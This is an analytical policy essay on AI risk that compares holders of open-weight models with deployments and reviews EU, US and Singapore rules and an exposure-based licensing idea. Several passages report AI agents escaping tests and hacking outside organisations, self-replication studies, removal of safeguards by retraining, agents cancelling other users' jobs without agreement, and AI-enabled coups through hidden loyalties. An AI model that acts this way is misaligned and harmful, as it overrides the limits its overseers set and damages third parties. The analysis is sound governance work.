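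The events at OpenAI suggest that the basic pattern can arise outside laboratory experiments, since nobody planted a cheater there. The agents had tasks they could not solve and a place to share ideas, and hundreds of them adopted a plan that began with a few. But they were running without the usual safeguards, on a test that asked them to hack, so their situation was about as far from an ordinary office deployment as the experiments are.

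## Are the two kinds of risk really separate?

A thought experiment can show whether a risk depends on holders or on deployments. If doubling the number of people who hold a model would increase the risk, even with every existing deployment's permissions, review schedule and connections unchanged, the risk depends on holders. If doubling the authority, horizon or coupling of each deployment would increase the risk with the same number of holders, it depends on deployments. Nobody can run this test on the real world, so the answers are judgements about how each kind of harm comes about.

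### Four dangers under the test

Suppose someone who wants to make a pathogen asks a chatbot for advice and does the laboratory work themselves. Under the many-holders formula, doubling the number of people who have the model can nearly double the risk, though the increase is smaller if the most dangerous people already have it. Giving the chatbot more permissions adds almost no risk, because the person carries out the advice.

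When a bank's trading agent misreads a price and sells too much, the size of the loss depends on how the bank has deployed the agent. Doubling the agent's trading limit can double the loss, and closer ties to other firms' systems can multiply the damage further. The bank's loss would not grow if a million more people downloaded the same model.

Losses from automated fraud depend on both how many people run agents and how long each agent can work. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each run an agent that cheats ten people a week out of $500 each, for a weekly total of $5 million. Doubling the number of fraudsters raises the total to $10 million, and so does letting each agent work long enough to cheat 20 people a week. Doing both raises it to $20 million.

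The last case is an AI system that escapes human control, meaning that it keeps acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. If only a developer's unreleased models could escape, the risk would depend on what the developer let its own agents do, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and having more holders of weaker models would not increase it. If open-weight models could also escape, every holder's computer would be another place where an escape might start.

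It is uncertain whether any model could escape. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties linked to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. It calls loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use, and all the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier. The paper adds that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically without taking irresponsible risks. More recently, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models could copy themselves between deliberately vulnerable test machines when instructed to. This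 does not show whether an agent would do so unprompted.

| Danger | Twice the holders, same deployments | Same holders, twice the authority, horizon or coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon advice | Up to twice the risk | Little change |
| Trading agent's failure | Little change | Twice the loss or more |
| Automated fraud | Up to twice the losses | About twice the losses |
| AI system escaping control | More risk only if widely held models can escape | More risk |

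Only the first two rows fit neatly under one kind of risk, and even they depend on simplifying assumptions.

### Reckless deployers

The test assumes that new holders don't affect existing deployments, but new holders also create deployments. If one deployer in 10,000 recklessly gives an agent too much authority, there will be about ten such agents among 100,000 deployers and 20 among 200,000. The number of highly dangerous deployments therefore grows even if the average deployment is no more dangerous than before.

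People who use OpenClaw, a popular program for running a personal agent, vary in how carefully they set it up. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes agents that work across their owners' files, emails and online accounts, and some owners trust them to trade shares. The designers meant the program to run privately on the owner's device. But according to *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, about 500,000 copies were reachable from the internet in late March 2026, and attackers could have taken over at least 15,000 of them through known flaws. One user quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) complained that the default settings gave full control to anyone who found the computer's internet address. Another had put the agent on a rented server to keep it away from personal files.

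These people are deployers, but many may not be holders, because OpenClaw can also use a closed model through a company's service. Reckless grants of authority therefore become more common as the number of deployers grows, whether or not anyone publishes weights. But when a model's weights are open, no company can cut off a dangerous user's access to it.

Some writers think this makes loss of control in open models a danger that nobody has a plan for. Most research on controlling AI assumes that whoever runs a system wants to control it, but among millions of holders, somebody won't. In 2023 an anonymous developer told an early agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, but a capable model given the same instruction might. Tse and colleagues report that holders can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they retrain it on ordinary, harmless data. *Open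 Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight models that people have deliberately retrained to disable their safeguards. A ban on open models would have to cover the whole world and take effect before they caught up with dangerous closed ones. Enforcing it against people who already had copies would require very intrusive surveillance.

The usual reply is that the leading developers will encounter the danger first. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. If the closed models are under control, people can use them during those months to prepare, and Alexander expects defenders to keep the advantage afterwards. He also thinks that people who hold an open model can use it but cannot improve on it as a leading developer could.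 This is a little too strong, because Z.ai greatly improved its open model's hacking ability by post-training alone, but few holders have Z.ai's resources.

*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”…* questions whether a lead of this kind is enough. It criticises *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress in which the leading models of early 2028 are frightening. With a one-year lag, the public would have equally capable models by early 2029, many without safeguards. Defenders of the forecast answer that progress will be so fast by then that a year-old model will be no match for the newest ones.

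Much therefore depends on how quickly a lead in AI turns into working defences. The reply also assumes that developers can control their own best models, but Alexander says nobody yet knows how to align AI. Using closed models to search for uncontrolled open ones would itself be a deployment with enormous authority, because the closed models would need access to many networks for long periods.

### Criminals with agents

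In the fraud example, the number of fraudsters depends partly on who can get the model, and the harm each one does depends on the deployment. But a criminal deployer wants the harm, so no bank manager or engineer will shorten the agent's horizon. The main limits on the harm are money, hardware and the victims' defences. Someone who has the weights has most of what they need to get advice on a weapon, because that takes very little computing power. A large automated operation, such as a thousand agents running around the clock, also requires a great deal of computing power.

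A criminal may not need to hold a model. The thieves who robbed Binance used the exchange's own AI tool, and anyone who took over an exposed OpenClaw agent would get whatever access its owner had given it. In such cases, one person acts maliciously and another has given the AI too much authority, so the event is both misuse and a deployment failure.

### Shared models

The table's second row covers only one bank. Suppose instead that 100 banks each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of a fault in their trading agent. The expected total loss is $1 million a year. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more banks have this loss in the same year is less than one in 10 million. But if all the banks use one model and the fault is in that model, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 lose the money at once. The expected total loss is the same, but a financial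 system that can absorb these losses one at a time may not survive all of them together.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also concludes, using mathematical models with invented numbers, that checks and reversible actions reduce the faults particular to one agent, but that the shared risk falls only if somebody prevents the common fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers could cover AI, attributes 80% of the market to three model providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns of the same danger outside banking, where agents that decide when to share personal data, or which posts to remove, could make the same mistake at many companies.

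Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, study the part of an agent's trading that does not push prices towards their true value. Call its variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between any two agents. The variance of the average across N agents is then

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

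Adding agents shrinks the first term, because independent errors cancel out. The second term stays the same however many agents there are.

To estimate ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across more agents could not reduce it below 0.010. With 100 agents, the variance of the average would therefore be about 0.010, compared with 0.0002 if their errors were independent. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, and whether the same company had built both made no significant difference. However, seven models yield only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so they provide weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would.

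Correlated behaviour can be useful. In a simulated market, prices stayed closer to their true value as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every agent kept receiving commentary that understated the true value by 25% to 30%, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline once AI agents did all the trading. Such unanimous and persistent misinformation would be unusual in a real market.

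Open weights make a shared fault harder to repair, because each holder has to install the fix, but they protect against another kind of joint failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that when a provider suddenly withdraws a model, many businesses are exposed at once. Businesses that hold the model's weights can keep running it.

### Agents that get in each other's way

Agents can also fail together when no model has a particular fault. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in four simulated settings where people with different aims share something scarce. Researchers share an overnight budget for running jobs, programmers share a queue for adding code before a release, patients share a full clinic calendar, and groups of friends or travellers share an order or a booking. Across 77 scenarios and up to five models, the study compared a single agent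 serving everybody to a team in which each person had their own agent. Only some teams could exchange messages directly. The study usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

Teams did worse than single agents in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent completed jobs worth 64% of the best possible total within the shared budget. Teams managed 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. In the clinic, the single agent both found an urgent patient a slot in time and rebooked the patient who had to move in 84% of cases, compared with about 70% for teams with messaging. In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's explicit request about twice as often as teams did.

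Larger teams were also more passive. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that took any action on the budget fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of 16. Some agents were too active instead. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without agreement, though Opus 5 never did. In the group orders, somebody nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often placed the order before the message arrived.

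Better rules for the shared system helped a lot. When the ordering system rejected orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without this change. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams to 95%, well above the single agent's. But somebody has to control the shared system or instruct every agent, and Paliskara and colleagues note that there may be no such person when agents from different owners happen to meet.

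The comparison favours the single agent because it sees everybody's requests, which rival companies would never allow. The failures are also mostly missed appointments and wasted budgets, which are far from catastrophic. Still, the results show a weakness in the doubling test. Each new agent that draws on the same budget or calendar affects all the others, so doubling the number of deployments can also change the coupling of each one.

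### A few holders with enormous deployments

Having more holders of an AI model can reduce one important risk, that a leader will use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers future AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, but such systems could replace them.

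Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen. AI systems that replace soldiers and civil servants could be loyal to one leader. A company's executives could build hidden loyalties into systems that a government or army later adopts. Or a small group could gain exclusive access to abilities nobody else can match. They estimate that the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI system by 2030 if AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain does. All of them could belong to one holder and work as one deployment.

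In the doubling test, giving such a deployment more authority increases the danger, but doubling the number of independent holders probably reduces it, because other groups could then use equally good systems to uncover or resist a plot. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share advanced capabilities with several independent parties and that armies buy AI from more than one provider. They also want to limit authority so that no one person directs enough military AI systems to stage a coup. But they call for strong security to keep unauthorised people away from models without safeguards, so their proposals don't support publishing weights.

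Alexander does see open weights as a protection against concentrated power, since they let people own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms. How much protection they give depends on the kind of concentration. A few companies may develop the best models, a few may run them for everyone else, or a few people may decide what the models do. One kind can exist without the others. For example, a handful of firms own most of the servers that other businesses rent, but the customers choose what to run on them.

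Control of this kind lasts only as long as the owners need their customers or have to obey their contracts. In a crisis, a company that owned both the model and the machines could cut off all its customers. People who hold the weights can keep using the model, but someone with one laptop has far less power than a company running a million copies. Counting the people who hold weights is a poor way to measure how widely power is spread, because computing power matters too.

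### Which dangers give a warning?

Alexander instead divides dangers by whether they come with a warning. In Alexander's account, governments hate paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after a small one. Campaigners should therefore save their limited influence for dangers where waiting for a small disaster would be too late. A takeover by a superintelligent AI is one of these, because such a system would hide its plans until ready to act.

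Alexander argues that misuse of open weights is different. Criminals would cause billions of dollars in losses by hacking, and governments would ban open weights long before the internet became unusable. Bioterrorism is more frightening, but most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and even two deaths from an AI-assisted attack would lead to a ban.

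Alexander acknowledges the main objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI goes from making attacks twice as effective to making them a thousand times as effective. That increase takes about nine doublings, which would take three years if effectiveness doubled every four months. The chance of at least one attempt in those three years would be only 26% if attempts happened once every ten years on average, but 95% if they happened once a year. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and thinks that hacking would alarm governments in any case.

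Hacking may not be a reliable warning, however, since even the PHP flaws of October 2026 led to no known mass exploitation. A government that did react to hacking might regulate software security and do little about biology. More importantly, a ban after the first disaster would not recall weights people had already downloaded, and better surrounding software could make those models more capable later. Waiting for a warning is safe only if the world can live indefinitely with every model published before it.

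Alexander's distinction also doesn't match the one between holders and deployments. The attack on Hugging Face came from a deployment that no outsider held, and Alexander lists it among the events that made people react. Ordinary deployment failures are often visible, but a skilled bioterrorist would hide their preparations, as would a scheming AI. When many people hold a model, clumsy attackers may alert others to the danger from skilled ones. Clumsy escape attempts by weaker AI systems could give a similar warning if people recognise them. OpenAI's staff saw an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion and let the tests continue.

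### Two causes of the same events

The distinction separates causes better than it separates events. The number of people who hold a model affects how many might set up a harmful deployment, while a deployment's authority, horizon and coupling affect how much harm it can do. Some events, such as automated fraud, depend on both, so the effects multiply. Halving both the number of fraudsters and the damage each agent can do would cut the losses to a quarter.

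The multiplication is only a first approximation, because shared faults cause losses to occur together and a wider spread of capable models can make a coup harder. But it explains why limits on deployments can offset some, but not all, of the growth in the number of holders. A bank will usually obey a cap on its trading agent, whereas a criminal with a private copy of the weights can ignore any limit that depends on the deployer's cooperation.

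## Do present laws regulate the model, the company or the deployment?

A rule on AI can apply to somebody because of a property of the model (such as its training compute), the size of the company or the purpose of the deployment. Laws in force in December 2026 use all three triggers, but hardly any depend on a deployment's authority, horizon or coupling.

### Europe's threshold for models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 began as a proposal to regulate uses of AI. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recounts that the 2021 proposal was strict about systems that screen job applicants and lenient about spam filters. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because thousands of products can be built on one model. Legislators therefore added duties for "providers", the Act's term for the companies that develop such models.

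Providers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Unless the model is open-source, they must also write technical documentation and give information about the model to businesses that build on it. If a model carries "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack, whether the model is open or closed.

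The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model does not pose this risk. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its test results, its number of weights or its reach in the European market.

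The laptop model in deployments A, B and C would probably fall below the threshold. Engineers usually estimate training compute as six operations for each weight and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 30 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data would take

6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10^24 operations,

about a quarter of the threshold. Its provider would owe the full duties only if the Commission singled the model out.

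Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, objects that the threshold ignores inference gain, which might let a model trained with 10^24 operations match one trained with 10^26, but still considers it useful for a first screening. The Act does recognise some factors that the threshold omits. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026), autonomy, access to tools and the possibility of removing safeguards bear on systemic risk. But the provider has to assess these factors in advance, and the provider of an open-weight model does not choose which tools the model is given.

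These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most large American developers and the French company Mistral have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Meta has not signed it.

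### Europe's rules for uses

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit scoring, policing, border control and critical infrastructure. Some of the high-risk rules bind the deployer. *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

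None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change in July, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

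A system already in service on those dates will come under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This could be a large gap for agents, because a company might deploy one in 2027 with permission to read files and later let it make payments. Nobody has settled whether new permissions count as a change of design, although they could greatly increase the damage an agent can do.

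The same regulation weakened a duty on everyone who provides or deploys AI. They used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

One new rule on use, which took effect on 2 December 2026, prohibits AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. Developers break the rule if they offer a system for that purpose, or if they fail to take reasonable precautions when such images are a foreseeable result. Deployers break it if they use any system to make such images, including one whose safeguards they have bypassed. The rule therefore divides responsibility according to what each party controls. Kapoor and colleagues had found that open models add considerable risk in this area.

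The EU AI Act's duties for deployers may not cover someone acting alone at home. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts people from these duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Criminal law may still apply to them.

### Models that never leave the company

An unreleased OpenAI research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume the Act exempts these models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines the Act's wording in detail.

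The case that the Act covers AI systems used in-house is fairly strong. It applies to a provider that puts a system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its European staff an in-house coding agent seems to meet this definition. The Act may also cover a system that runs in California if employees in Europe use its output.

The wording for general-purpose models is narrower, because their providers' duties begin only when a model goes on the market. But under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), a model counts as on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. Pistillo argues that this would cover most models that companies use internally, since a model needs tools and permissions to do much work.

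The same recital excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could rely on this exclusion, but an agent that helps build the company's next commercial model seems fairly essential to its products.

There are also two exemptions for research. The first covers systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo interprets its limits by analogy with European chemicals law, which separates small-scale scientific work under controlled conditions from research aimed at products. On this reading, training a small model to study deception would be exempt, but using an agent to improve the next commercial model would not. Pistillo acknowledges that scale is an uncertain guide, since some scientific experiments, such as the Large Hadron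 Collider, are very large. Moreover, European data-protection law counts privately funded technological development as scientific research.

The second exemption covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. It fits OpenAI's tests better, because they were testing the agents' hacking ability. MLex (2026) reports that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test is unclear. If the exemption still applied after an escape, the law would treat tests that failed to contain a model as leniently as tests that contained it.

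The Commission may soon have to take a position. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them. In Anthropic's case, a testing partner had mistakenly left Claude connected to the real internet, and the model broke into three organisations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026) adds that the Commission sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on 24 November.

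On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

This approach might avoid part of the dispute about internal use. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. The Commission could therefore argue that OpenAI assessed the risks of its commercial models badly. This argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, than for the research model.

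### Orders and state laws in the United States

The US federal government has no comparable statute. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American companies in August that the programme would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals. At that time, the government had not published the testing framework and was considering keeping it private.

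The exemption affects the government's control over open-weight models more than its knowledge of them. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, and government testers had already examined Kimi K3 without needing its developer to volunteer. But once a model is published, testing can no longer lead the developer to delay the release or strengthen the safeguards on copies people already have.

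The government has also used export controls, a much blunter tool. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that in June the Commerce Department, citing national security, used them to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, including Claude Fable 5. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

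In this case, officials acted on their judgement of a particular model. That allowed the government to move quickly, but Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider such regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes. The order to suspend access also worked only because Anthropic still held the weights and could turn the service off. If the company had published the weights, the order would not have stopped existing copies from running.

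California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. It places most of its duties on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and explain how they follow it. Pistillo notes that SB 53 expressly requires them to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also send the state regular summaries of those assessments.

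In California, this settles the question that remains open in Europe, but only for very large dangers. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. No reported harm from the attack on Hugging Face comes close to either threshold. A developer could comply fully with this duty and still run many internal agents whose failures would cost other companies millions of dollars.

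New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. After amendments, it closely follows California's law, including on internal use, but developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Regulating the company

California's SB 53 is partly a rule about companies because it includes a revenue test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes making the company the main trigger for regulation. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

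Their first reason is that inference gain has made training compute a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the usual thresholds. Training compute is also getting harder to measure. Regulators would have to decide, for example, whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

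Some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a rival government steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security. It might also combine a capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons with a weaker model that has it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on use have different faults. Users can rarely detect a tendency to deceive that arose during training, and the rules can cover too many people. They discuss a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI decisions affecting access to jobs. A small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed one, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

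A company-level rule could instead require large developers to report regularly on new capabilities, tests and risky internal deployments. Nobody would need to decide whether an update counts as a new model, or whether an internal model is on the market. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI's July tests without the European argument about exemptions. The proposal leaves open how strict the duties should be, from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

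Companies might try to stay under the limit by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious.

They take a second objection more seriously. If models well behind the frontier become dangerous, a rule for the biggest spenders will miss many of the people who can do harm. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possession would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules, since their systems would be the most capable.

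Open weights make this weakness worse because a developer might spend $1 billion on a model and publish it, after which others who may spend nothing on AI research decide what it may do. The company running deployment C could therefore be far below any sensible spending threshold while operating the most dangerous of the three deployments. A spending rule could make the developer test the model before publication, but it would not cover the purchasing agent's payment limits.

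### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's IMDA framework for agents, described earlier, comes closest to addressing authority and horizon directly. It recommends that organisations give an agent only the tools and data its task needs, and decide beforehand which actions a person must approve. Payments, permanent deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse are obvious candidates. It also recommends that organisations make sure approval does not become a formality. However, companies are not legally required to follow the framework.

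Few other governments seem to have reached even this point. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a mainly Chinese group of experts, assessed public information from 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions and controlling their deployment, though what governments publish may differ from what they enforce. The report recommends dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control over models, permissions and applications.

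### Three deployments under these rules

Suppose all three deployments run in the EU on the laptop model, whose developer is a large American company. The table shows which duties each deployment would create.

| Rule | A: chatbot on a laptop | B: coding agent | C: purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Developer only | Developer only | Developer only |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | None | None | None for ordinary purchases |
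| EU duty to support staff's understanding of AI | None, because the use is private | Company | Company |
| California's SB 53 | Developer only, if it has also trained a model above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Singapore's guidance, if the company chose to follow it | None, because the chatbot is not an agent | Limit access; review changes | Limit access; require approval for payments |

The rules apply to the developer in all three cases, but the developer does not know that C exists. The company that does know has almost no duties specific to AI. It must support its staff's understanding of the technology, but even this duty is disputable if the agent software is open source, because the AI Act exempts many systems released under open-source licences. If the agent writes to people at other firms, European transparency rules also require the agent's provider to make sure they know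 they are dealing with AI. Ordinary contract, data-protection and liability law still applies, though much of it takes effect only after something has gone wrong.

Apart from the advice in the last row, the table would stay the same if C's payment limit rose from $500 to $5 million, if it ran for six months without review, or if it were connected to 50 more suppliers. But a company that used the same model to rank job applicants would face the high-risk rules from December 2027, even if the system could only make suggestions. Strict rules for hiring make sense because a biased system can harm people who never learn why they were rejected. The list of high-risk uses is based on the subject of a decision and the rights at stake, so it doesn't cover an agent that buys office supplies, even one that can lose a great deal of money.

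If C used a closed model, the developer could notice strange behaviour and cut off access. With open weights, only a cloud host might do so. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that the law professor Ellen Goodman told a panel in September that "no one knows how to deal with" distributed open-weight models. But for C, part of the difficulty comes from where legislators have placed the duties. The deployer is an identifiable company with a bank account, and it alone sets the agent's payment limit and decides how often someone reviews the agent's work.

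## How can a running deployment be governed, whatever model it uses?

Deployment C, the purchasing agent, cannot spend anything until a bank makes the payment, and the bank can refuse without knowing which model the agent uses. Rules can apply at points like this one, where a system's output becomes an action, no matter how many people hold the model's weights. American stock markets have had such a rule since 2011.

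### The precedent of automated trading

Anyone may write or own a trading algorithm, but its orders reach an exchange only through a broker or dealer with access to that exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission regulates this step through its market-access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). A broker must set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for itself, and reject any order that would exceed them. It must also reject orders of an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

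None of these checks depends on how the algorithm works. A ten-line formula and a neural network face the same limits.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what can happen without adequate controls. Knight was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of its eight order-sending servers but missed the eighth, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That program split large orders into small ones and was meant to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares, but it never retested the rest. On 1 August 2012 a setting meant for the new software switched on the old program, which turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion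 of positions it did not want and lost more than $460 million on them.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At the morning's average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about one second. Senior staff saw the account growing, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. People cannot supervise a system by watching it when it makes nearly 1,500 trades a second, so 45 minutes is a very long horizon for such a system.

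The market-access rule was already in force that morning, and Knight had concluded in its own assessment that it complied. The case is good evidence for automatic limits, but it also shows that requiring them by law doesn't guarantee that anyone builds them.

The comparison with AI agents is imperfect for three reasons. Every order to an exchange goes through a broker, but an agent can act through a bank, an email account, a code repository or an ordinary web form. Software can check an order almost instantly because it is just a stock, a price and a quantity, but no such check shows whether a supplier is honest. An agent may also try to get around its limits, for example by splitting its payments to avoid review, which Knight's faulty program did not do.

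Agents have no single point of control, so several parties would have to share the work that brokers do in the stock market. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where governments set standards for cars, license drivers and can take away a bar's licence. For an agent, the equivalent parties are its deployer, the firms it deals with, and its cloud host if it has one.

### Which deployments should the rules cover?

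A legislature or regulator would have to decide this. Existing laws mostly look at training compute, company size or purpose, and so miss deployment C. A trigger based on authority and horizon could use the most that a deployment might lose before a person next reviews its work:

exposure = largest loss per action × number of actions before review

If deployment C can lose $50,000 at each of 2,000 steps, its exposure is $100 million. If deployment B, the coding agent, can lose $500 per step and an engineer reviews its work every 20 steps, its exposure is $10,000. Deployment A, the chatbot on a laptop, has zero exposure.

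Coupling is harder to include because nobody knows how many further failures each failure will cause. A regulator could use a crude multiplier based on the three kinds of deployment that Reid and colleagues distinguish. The multiplier might be 1 where one organisation governs every agent, somewhere in between for a shared platform with agreed rules, and 10 where agents from different organisations meet with no common authority. If C's suppliers use their own agents and no common rules apply, C's adjusted exposure is $1 billion.

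These numbers are illustrative, but the deployer could work out most of them from its own settings before anything goes wrong, and an inspector could check them. A deployer can also lower its adjusted exposure by adding safeguards. If C's owner capped total spending at $20,000 a week and had a manager review the purchases every week, adjusted exposure would fall from $1 billion to $200,000. A company can't reduce its obligations this way under a rule about training compute.

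Money is a poor measure of some harms. An agent that can disclose medical records or control industrial equipment should count as high-risk whatever its spending limit, so a workable rule would need a short list of such powers as well as a formula.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence for each high-risk deployment, much as regulators certify aircraft. The application would describe the model, its data, the actions it can take, the role of humans, the shutdown controls and the intended use. The same model could therefore pass in one setting and fail in another. An assessor would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and every score would have to reach a threshold. Licences would expire, and the issuer could revoke them after an incident.

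The individual deployment is the right unit to license, but no accepted test scores "alignment" out of 100, and a threshold based on an unreliable score gives false confidence. Firms also change an agent's tools far more often than airlines change their aircraft. Advance licensing is therefore most plausible for the few deployments with the greatest exposure.

Any such system depends heavily on what deployers declare. Deployers know their agents best, but they have a reason to understate what the agents can do. Permissions tend to grow after launch, so each significant new permission should trigger a new calculation.

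### Authority that is narrow and runs out

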